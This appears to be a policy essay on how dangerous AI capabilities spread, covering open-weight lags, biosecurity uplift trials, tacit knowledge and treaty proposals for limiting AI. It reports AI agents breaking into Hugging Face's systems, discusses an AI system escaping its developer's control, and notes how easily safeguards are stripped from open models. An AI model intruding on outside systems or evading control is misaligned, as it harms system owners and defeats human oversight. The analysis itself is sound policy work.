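Running a model takes chips, as training does, so a company with a large data centre can run many more copies than someone with a stolen model and a few servers, and could use them for defence. A shortage of chips limits projects that need thousands of AI agents working for months, such as automating a research laboratory, but does little to stop a small attack. AISI's figures imply that a full attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so a thousand attempts would cost at most about $46,000. Someone who needs a single good answer about a pathogen would pay even less.

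### When a few months is enough

Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or careless people. Whether a few months is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can act.

The open-weight lag may be long enough to patch well-maintained software. A company with early access to the best closed model can look for flaws in its own products, fix them and send customers the update within weeks. For this reason, AISI treats the lag as preparation time. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had recorded, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would have reached that level between August and November. AISI warned that its results could not predict this, and Kimi K3's performance suggests that copying a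 large jump can take longer than copying a small one.

Some defenders have much less time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The developers had already repaired these flaws, so they would have needed to deliver the repairs sooner to protect users. Hospitals and other organisations that update their computers slowly would remain exposed for longer.

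In biology, a few months is too short to build defences. The US policy on synthetic DNA takes 340 days to come fully into force, longer than any of the recent lag estimates, and a bill to cover all suppliers had been before Congress for ten months without passing. Governments would also need time to develop and produce vaccines. They therefore have to build these defences before a test shows that a model is dangerous. Pilz and colleagues recommend controls on laboratory equipment and DNA orders partly because such controls would still work after the knowledge had spread.

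The lag before others match a model also starts before anyone is sure the model is dangerous. Testing for danger can be long and inconclusive, as Anthropic found with its laboratory trial. If a developer spends three months establishing what its model can do, a four-month lag leaves one month to respond.

Time helps least when the danger is that nobody can control a model. The first company to discover that it can't control its model might decide not to release it or build another, but others could train one as costs fell. Pilz and colleagues think a joint pause by the leading developers could work while few companies have the capability. A long pause would require governments to supervise computing power worldwide, and even then it might not hold indefinitely.

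### Do safeguards survive the release of weights?

After a developer openly releases a model's weights, it can no longer watch for misuse, block dangerous requests or ban users. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but AISI says people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily.

Recent open models had weak safeguards even in their original form. V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks but complied when the testers asked again. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. AISI thinks several measures together could reduce the risk, including changes to how developers train and audit models, but that none of them guarantees safety.

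Supporters of openness have good arguments too. A hospital or a government office can run an open model on its own computers without sending confidential data to an AI company. The supplier cannot change or withdraw the model, so users can depend on it. Outside researchers can examine the weights, which some kinds of safety research require. AISI staff use open models for such research.

Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders and that the industry "shouldn’t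 open-source dangerous capabilities".

The argument about power is harder to answer. If only a few companies and governments had the best models, they could decide who used them and on what terms, and outsiders would have little chance of noticing abuse. Open weights make outsiders less dependent on these few, though by less than supporters sometimes suggest, because using a model at scale also requires many chips. A company with a hundred times as many chips as a small competitor would still have much more power, even if both ran the same model.

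Most of these benefits do not depend on releasing the most capable model as soon as it is ready. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers give selected researchers controlled access to the weights, which would allow independent study without an irreversible release. This would do less for small businesses or for people who distrust whoever selects the researchers. A reasonable compromise would be to hold back a model only if it is the first to offer a seriously dangerous capability, and to allow its release once defences are ready. Holding back a model achieves little if anyone can already download an equally dangerous one.

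Such a rule would need to apply to developers in several countries. The open-weight models that did best in the 2026 cyber tests all came from Chinese companies, so an American rule on releasing weights would not have applied to them. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web.

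## Whether knowledge is enough: practical skill and trials of AI assistance

Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model that contains a great deal of information about virology, but making a virus would still require laboratory work. The comparison between AI and biotechnology assumes that both hazards spread through knowledge that is easy to obtain. If an attacker also needs practical skill, that assumption exaggerates the biological danger, though it could still hold for AI hazards that involve no laboratory.

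### Skill that written instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill, such as riding a bicycle, that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not convey. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that bomb design also depends on such skill, so if the designers retired without training successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb.

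In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, who worked there, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers trying to copy it took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. British scientists had helped to build the American bomb, but Britain's copy also took longer than the original and differed from it.

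Both countries also had to produce plutonium, so neither delay measures skill alone. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that someone prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Their case is more convincing for advanced weapons. American designers told them that computer programs of up to a million lines had not replaced human judgement, and that only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained. But a terrorist would be satisfied with a crude device, so the need for fissile material remains a more dependable barrier than the need for skill.

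### Biological programmes and Aum Shinrikyo

Biological weapons have no such material, so skill matters more. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, studied past programmes and concluded that collecting the right information and experts did not guarantee success. Results also depended on how managers organised the work and whether colleagues could learn from each other. Secrecy made such learning harder because people could not freely share what they knew.

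She developed the argument in a 2014 book, which Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) discuss in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning and secrecy encouraged staff to follow approved procedures and even fake results. The American programme suffered from poor coordination and repeated reorganisation. The Soviet programme nevertheless produced agents by the tonne, so a government with enough money and time can overcome bad management. Eden also asks whether the argument will still hold as newer tools make genetic changes much easier.

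Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* warns that intelligence analysts will misjudge biological threats if they neglect questions like these. According to Patel, Vogel complained in a 2013 talk that analysts concentrate on written knowledge and forget tacit knowledge.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the best-known example of a private group that failed with biological weapons. In the early 1990s it had a great deal of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. It tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. The cult kept the work secret and relied on its own followers, who had little experience producing such agents. Ouagrham-Gormley finds that organisational problems hindered Aum much as they had hindered larger programmes. The cult then turned to a nerve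 agent, and in March 1995 it killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground.

Aum's failure is reassuring about similar groups, but it is one case from before most people had the internet. AI could also make secrecy less of an obstacle. A secret group that needs expert advice normally has to recruit someone, who might talk to the police. A model running on the group's own computer can give advice without anyone else knowing. It cannot demonstrate a technique by hand, but it could answer many of the questions that Aum's members couldn't ask anyone.

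### The laboratory trial of 2025

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra success that AI gives someone compared with other sources, such as the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test of uplift so far, which took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless stand-in for the virus.

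The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone and without instruction, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI models (5.2% of their group) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) who had only the internet. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The group with models did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, but chance could explain that difference too.

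Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned, but it agrees with their finding that participants with models got further through the steps of each task even when they did not finish.

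The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on an outcome this rare. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the success rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its result does not show that the models gave no help.

The conditions also differed from those of real misuse, some making the work easier and others making it harder. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also did each task separately and never had to carry out a whole project. But they had only eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker might practise for years, and they could not study at home or ask anyone for help. Half were studying biological subjects, so the group was not typical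 of the public.

### Wrong advice as well as missing skill

Some readers took the trial as proof that tacit knowledge protects the public. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another explanation in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, focused on one of the core tasks. The task began with planning that participants could do entirely on a computer, followed by practical work.

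By the new count, only 29 of the 77 people with models had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) completed the task. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people planned correctly, which made poor laboratory technique seem to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues blame part of the failure on the models, which often gave wrong advice. They say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. By a rough calculation, better advice could have doubled the number of participants who completed the task. Sixty requested materials, and if all of them had received a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed it.

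That figure is probably too high, because people who found the right plan despite bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Seventeen of the 29 failed even with a workable plan, so technique was also an obstacle. Still, the analysis undermines any claim that the trial measured a fixed barrier of manual skill. Only another trial with current models could show how much of the barrier remains, and nobody appears to have published one.

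Other SecureBio scientists question how high the barrier ever was. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They believe the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and point out that many thousands of students, some still at school, learn them.

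The trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, far more than the researchers had expected. But students normally have teachers and a working laboratory, and very few participants managed all the core tasks. Jia and colleagues are persuasive about single skills but less so about a whole project, where one mistake can spoil weeks of work.

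### Tests on computers

Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people questions and programming tasks related to biosecurity. Participants with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with LLMs outscored experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available.

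The multiple sounds more impressive than the underlying scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a personal blog post, puts the novices at about 5% without models and 17% with them. That would be a ratio closer to 3.4, and would mean that novices with models still got most answers wrong. The comparison with experts was also uneven, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, while the novices had ample time. Ten participants did all the written tests, so a few unusual people could have affected the results considerably.

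Models often did better alone than when novices used them. In one virology troubleshooting test reported in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts scored 22%, novices with models scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices evidently failed to get the models' best answers or did not trust them. People may improve with practice, or leave more of the work to the model.

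Together, the two studies suggest that test scores do not predict well what a novice can do in a laboratory. They better reflect what a model knows, and so how much it might help someone who already has the practical skill. The computer study also weakens the case for relying on refusals, since nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

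### Designed viruses and automated laboratories

In a study published in *Science* in August 2026, researchers used AI to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) calls the work a powerful warning sign but notes that the viruses do not infect people.

This is a different danger from a chatbot that helps beginners. The designers were specialists with an excellent laboratory, and they had to make the designs to find out which ones worked. The study shows that AI can produce a working virus that does not occur in nature. It leaves open whether the method would work for viruses that infect people, which are harder to design and test. If it did, skilled teams and governments would benefit first.

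Automated laboratories could matter more to people without skill, because robots would do the work that beginners do badly. The software directing the robots would still need the expert judgement that takes people years to learn. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents in simulated copies of real laboratories and describes failures of this judgement. Some agents never carried out an experiment they had planned, and others carried it out but misread the result. One agent repeated a growth test twice, got a low reading both times and still called the sample normal. A simulation cannot show how often these failures would happen with real equipment, and newer models may fail less often.

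An automated laboratory also gives governments a new place to intervene. Its operator can check who the customer is and what the robots are about to make, as a DNA supplier can. That advantage would disappear if people could afford to own the equipment privately.

### What developers report about their 2026 models

Developers' own tests provide more recent evidence than the published trials. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The same finding might have met the threshold's earlier wording, which the company replaced in May.

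Such reports are useful because outsiders can test a model without its safeguards only if the developer allows it. But the developer chooses the tests, interprets the results and has a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic's statement also concerns well-resourced groups, which already have equipment and trained staff and mainly lack what a model can supply, so it does not contradict a laboratory trial of novices.

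### Cyberattacks need no laboratory

A model can give someone who asks for help with a cyberattack the program that carries it out, but someone who asks for help with a pathogen receives text and must still do the difficult physical work. An AI agent can also run the program, see why it failed and try again within seconds, so it can learn by trial and error without human hands, while a biologist may wait days for the result of one experiment.

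Hacking also requires tacit knowledge, but an agent can practise much of it on a computer. Tests of cyber skill therefore resemble real attacks much more closely than a biology questionnaire resembles lab work. In the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, the models carried out the steps themselves. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems, and nothing comparable has happened in biology.

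Attacks meant to damage machinery are a partial exception. The Stuxnet program, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant and came to light in 2010, required detailed knowledge of the equipment there. Its makers reportedly tested it on real centrifuges first. Most criminals, however, want money or data and do not need such tests.

### Where a physical step remains

| Hazard | Physical step after someone has the model | Who could intervene |
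|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Obtaining fissile material | Inspectors and exporting governments |
| Biological attack | Obtaining materials, then making, testing and releasing the agent | DNA suppliers, equipment sellers and laboratories for hire |
| Cyberattack on data or software | None, apart from finding computers to run the model | Mainly the owners of the systems under attack |
| Cyberattack on machinery | Sometimes, practising on similar equipment | Equipment makers and plant operators |
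| AI system outside its developer's control | The system needs chips to run on | Data-centre owners, if they know it is there |

A biological attack therefore requires several physical steps that a cyberattack does not, and governments can intervene at those steps even after a model has spread. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, calls information from a model "one small step" on a long path to an attack. In *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (RAND, 2026), she recommends putting obstacles along the whole path. Developers would restrict dangerous information and suppliers would screen orders for DNA. Health authorities would watch for early signs of misuse, and governments would prepare to respond quickly and identify the attacker.

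Lack of skill is a less dependable obstacle than a supplier's refusal. Nobody can inspect or enforce it, and it weakens whenever models give better advice or machines take over more of the laboratory work. Model refusals are no substitute, since Guerra's team found that removing safeguards from open-weight models was cheap and easy. For cyberattacks, the remaining defence is to fix software before attackers reach it, which puts the burden on every organisation that owns a vulnerable computer.

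## Proposals for an international AI agreement

A cyberattack has no laboratory stage where a supplier or inspector could intervene, and an AI system outside its developer's control might need only chips to run on. Several authors therefore want governments to agree on limits before anyone builds the most dangerous systems. Some proposals copy the nuclear system by having inspectors count chips or supervise training. Others resemble the ban on biological weapons and would forbid a harmful use of AI without giving inspectors anything to measure.

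### Proposals modelled on nuclear inspection

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI. The agency would supervise any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test them against safety standards, and restrict how developers released and secured them. Projects below that level could continue without this kind of regulation. The three suggested tracking computing power and energy use, but did not explain what governments would gain by joining.

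Haydn Belfield, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has proposed an agreement inspired by the NPT under which only countries with adequate domestic regulation could have powerful chips, according to Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Governments would accept rules in exchange for access to the technology, as members of the nuclear treaty do. The offer would appeal most to countries that must import their chips and less to China, which is building its own supply chain.

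*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, treats the spread of AI to terrorists separately from rivalry between great powers. Governments would keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips much as they track fissile material, protecting model weights from theft and requiring safeguards on models that the public can use. The great powers would restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to build a dominant AI system.

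This plan could start without a treaty between the United States and China. But a government can only sabotage a project it knows about, so each side would still need good information about the other's training runs. The threat of sabotage would also give both sides a reason to hide their data centres or put them underground, which would make later inspection harder.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much more intelligent than humans at all mental tasks until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium and borrowed from the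 nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The limit would rule out another run the size of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, but people could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limit, members would first have to find the world's AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant ways to check remotely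 how the chips were being used.

Sixteen chips running at the speed assumed earlier for an H100 would need 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could match a present-day run of 10^24 operations in about 67 days. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the chips would need little more than a week.

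Scher and colleagues want to ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could monitor compliance through interviews, intelligence and whistleblower schemes. Inspectors would also confirm that permitted training runs used only approved methods. This part of the plan resembles biotechnology controls more than nuclear controls because it tries to govern what skilled people do with knowledge they already have, and it is the part a secretive government could evade most easily.

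| Proposal | What authorities would count or inspect | What they would forbid or restrict | What members would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders, 2023 | Computing power, energy use and the most capable systems | Unsafe release or poor security of those systems | Not specified |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 | Advanced chips and their buyers | The spread of chips, weights and dangerous abilities to terrorists | Protection from a shared threat |
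| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Chips, training runs and researchers' work | Training above 10^24 operations, and research that would undermine the limit | Supervised use of AI chips, and possibly security benefits |

The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governed the treaty. Countries outside the treaty could not own chips that might be used to develop the forbidden systems. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and members could then disrupt a project by other means. Members would have to help stop violations anywhere, or at least not obstruct the effort, a stronger duty than the nuclear treaty imposes.

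Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful advances and the American lead, expose some secrets, and create openings for authoritarian abuse. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller might prefer to keep the chip inventory and drop the research ban, but the inventory would then become less useful every year.

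### Banning help with biological weapons

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed several "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Like the purpose test in the Biological Weapons Convention, this rule covers methods that haven't been invented yet, but it doesn't specify a quantity that inspectors could measure.

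The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids governments to make biological weapons by any method, so an AI agreement would mainly add a duty to control private AI developers. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is a precedent because it requires every country to outlaw helping private groups that seek such weapons. Governments could require developers to test their models, block dangerous requests and protect the model weights.

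Testers can question a released model directly, which is easier than gaining entry to a secret laboratory. They would still have to decide what counts as a substantial increase in ability, which proved hard to measure in the laboratory trials of novices. They also could not test a model that a government kept for its own weapons programme.

Lewis (2026) considers calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality" in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis. He thinks governments would first have to see the danger the same way, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agree that they must deal with it together. He also wants few participants. In his view, the UN has too many members to start the talks, and company executives should not take part as equals of governments.

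Lewis wrote at the end of August 2026 that China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. Less than four weeks later, China agreed to a dialogue on those risks, but not to any limits. Lewis also warned that China might negotiate mainly to slow American progress, noting that in talks on conventional arms it had proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Countries could use the same tactic in negotiating a compute threshold, because one with less efficient chips or methods would want a different threshold than its rival would.

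On verification, Lewis points out that officials once considered restricting breweries because their equipment can also grow germs. He also cites the American bombing of a Sudanese drugs factory in 1998, after satellite images and a soil sample seemed to link it to weapons. Lewis describes the suspected weapons as biological, but the US government's suspicions concerned an ingredient for a nerve agent. The example still shows how dangerous it can be to act on remote evidence about a dual-use plant.

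He is less convincing when he argues that AI does not change the reasons for not using biological weapons. These weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. Those risks discourage governments and most armed groups but might not deter someone who wanted to kill indiscriminately. His short list of past attacks also omits the 2001 anthrax letters.

### Lessons from five security agreements

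Wasil and colleagues looked for lessons in the IAEA's safeguards, the Biological Weapons Convention and three other arrangements. They conclude that an AI agreement will need strong verification, some way to protect secrets, benefits that persuade governments to join, and technical staff who can keep up with the field.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors a power that the IAEA lacks. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection, which may begin at 12 hours' notice. The suspect cannot refuse, and the treaty's 41-member council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the power existed mainly as a threat.

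Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. Inspectors gathered evidence against it, and in 2021 the other members suspended some of its rights under the treaty, but Russia used its Security Council veto to protect it. An AI agency that relied on the Council would have the same problem, because the United States and China can veto action against themselves.

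The START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, did not require many countries to agree. The first allowed each side to station inspectors permanently at certain missile plants. Under the later New START treaty, the two governments relied on periodic visits and exchanges of data. Russia stopped the visits in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both sides said they would stay within the limits, but neither could then fully check whether the other did. An AI agreement between the United States and China could likewise break down over a dispute unrelated to AI.

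Governments coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996. It has no inspectors and no procedure for expelling members, and its decisions require consensus. Russia has obstructed updates to the arrangement's control lists, so other members have adopted some controls outside it. AI changes so quickly that a consensus rule could leave the agreed thresholds out of date within a year or two.

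Wasil and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could borrow from START, or that a broader agreement could reserve seats for the leading AI powers. Their emphasis on verification is sensible, but five cases cannot show that inspection caused governments to comply. Governments may also accept inspectors mainly where the technology makes inspection tolerable.

### When inspection reveals too much

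Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* offers a theory of why some technologies are easier to inspect than others. An agreement is possible only if each government can accept enough inspection to expose cheating. Exposing cheating takes more inspection when military and civilian uses look alike, and governments can accept less inspection when the technology is deeply embedded in the armed forces and the economy.

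| | Not deeply embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Easiest, since governments can check from a distance | Possible, since inspectors need not look closely |
| Uses look alike | Possible with intrusive inspection, as with nuclear technology | Hardest, as with biotechnology |

Chips are the part of AI that comes closest to the nuclear case, although a chip looks the same whatever it is calculating. Inspectors can count chips without learning what they are used for, and a count reveals relatively little beyond the size and location of a country's computing resources. Governments might still object, because an enemy could use an inventory as a list of targets.

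Training runs are among the hardest activities to inspect, because an inspector might have to examine a model's data and code to learn what it is for. As with a vaccine plant, the information an inspector needs is often what the owner most wants to hide.

Weights pose a different problem because a finished general-purpose model can serve both uses at once. Inspectors could test the model and learn what it can do without learning how the developer made it. But they could not confirm that no other copies existed, and giving them the file would create another opportunity for theft.

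A limit on the size of training runs would avoid some of these difficulties. If a treaty prohibited every run above 10^24 operations, inspectors would not have to decide whether a larger run was for medicine or for war. The Acheson-Lilienthal report used the same reasoning when it proposed to make any national enrichment plant a violation. But the rule would also stop harmless projects, and inspectors would still have to verify that nobody was disguising one large run as many small ones.

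The theory also suggests that waiting could make an agreement harder, because as companies and armies use AI for more of their work, each inspection will expose more unrelated secrets. Fear of losing control of AI could make an agreement easier. A government that believed it might lose control of a system would have less to gain from cheating than one that wanted a weapon, and might accept more intrusive inspections to make sure its rival had stopped too.

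### Objections to copying the nuclear system

Negotiators drew much of the line between civilian and military nuclear technology themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty even provided for peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers hoped to use for digging canals, and India described its 1974 test as one. The 20% boundary between low and highly enriched uranium is also a convention. Klyman and Piliero object that AI lacks a clear line between civilian and military use, but they assume that nuclear technology came with one. Governments could likewise agree on a line for AI, though with uranium they had a physical scale on which to draw it.

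According to UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for superintelligent AI*, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that the industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it depends on the text chosen and is weak evidence of whether a model can design a virus or evade its monitors. Their proposal would also need the other tests they mention, run by someone outside the companies.

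AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects more broadly that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry. It also argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium, because companies smuggle chips, rivals will learn to make them, and better methods reduce the number needed. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru that verifying a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible, partly because so many people use the technology.

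These points count heavily against any attempt to control AI in general, but less against a treaty limited to the largest training runs, which few organisations can afford. AI Frontiers is right that, even for those runs, export controls are only a delaying measure.

According to the commentary, a country gains enormously from its first nuclear weapon, even an old design, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This leaves no obvious threshold for an AI agreement to set, but it could also make the agreement more stable, because a small violation would bring only a small advantage. The exception would be a system so capable that whoever built it first gained a lasting lead. The commentary treats the possibility of such a system as unproven, while Scher and colleagues base their treaty on it.

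AI Frontiers would rather copy bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that sets standards for air travel. Regroup Playbook's newsletter *Look to the Skies* also favours aviation as a model, because its rules have adapted as the industry grew and moved from propeller planes to largely automated jets. The UN agency audits national regulators, and a country that distrusts another's safety checks can bar its airlines. Governments could similarly bar AI products from countries with weak rules. This would suit commercial products and accidents, but it would have little effect on a secret military project with no need for foreign customers.

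Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that this makes it harder for officials to know what is happening and to keep up. A treaty is still possible, because governments can pass laws that bind companies, and inspectors already visit private chemical plants. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have also signed an open letter asking the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to Regroup Playbook.

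The essay also notes that AI has had no catastrophe like Hiroshima to create lasting political pressure. The incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems did no large-scale damage and seem remote to most people. But governments banned biological weapons without such a disaster. In 1995 they also agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind soldiers, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for banning a weapon before it is widely used. Both examples are only partly reassuring, because armies could give up those weapons more easily than advanced AI.

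According to Digi24, the essay also warns that admirers of nuclear control overrate its success. Sweden and Switzerland gave up weapons projects because of their cost, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. France and China joined the treaty only in 1992, and the world came close to nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis. This history is a good reason not to expect a new agency to solve the problem alone. It does not show that inspection was useless, because governments had to learn of a weapons project before they could put pressure on it.

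Other critics worry about the attitudes the nuclear comparison encourages. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to comparisons with the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a similar programme for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and the next year the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

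People who see AI as a race to a single finish line tend to regard inspection as a delay that helps the enemy. That is a reason to avoid the Manhattan Project as a model, but it doesn't apply to the treaties that governments later negotiated to control nuclear weapons. Gibbons herself finds part of the nuclear comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions, so both raise the question of whether one person should have so much power.

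### Diplomacy by December 2026

In late September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they could not agree on a name for the talks. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November.

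Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance their AI dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and warning each other of serious incidents. The aims are modest, but shared testing methods could later help the two governments agree on what counts as a dangerous model.

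After the meeting, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the commitment both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi wanted the countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

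This commitment is closer in form to the biological ban than to nuclear safeguards. It restricts how armies use a technology but doesn't limit how much of it they may have. Bessent described no method of checking compliance, and a simple one is hard to imagine, since an outsider watching an attack could not tell whether an officer had approved it or a program had acted alone. The promise may hold anyway, because both governments have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons.

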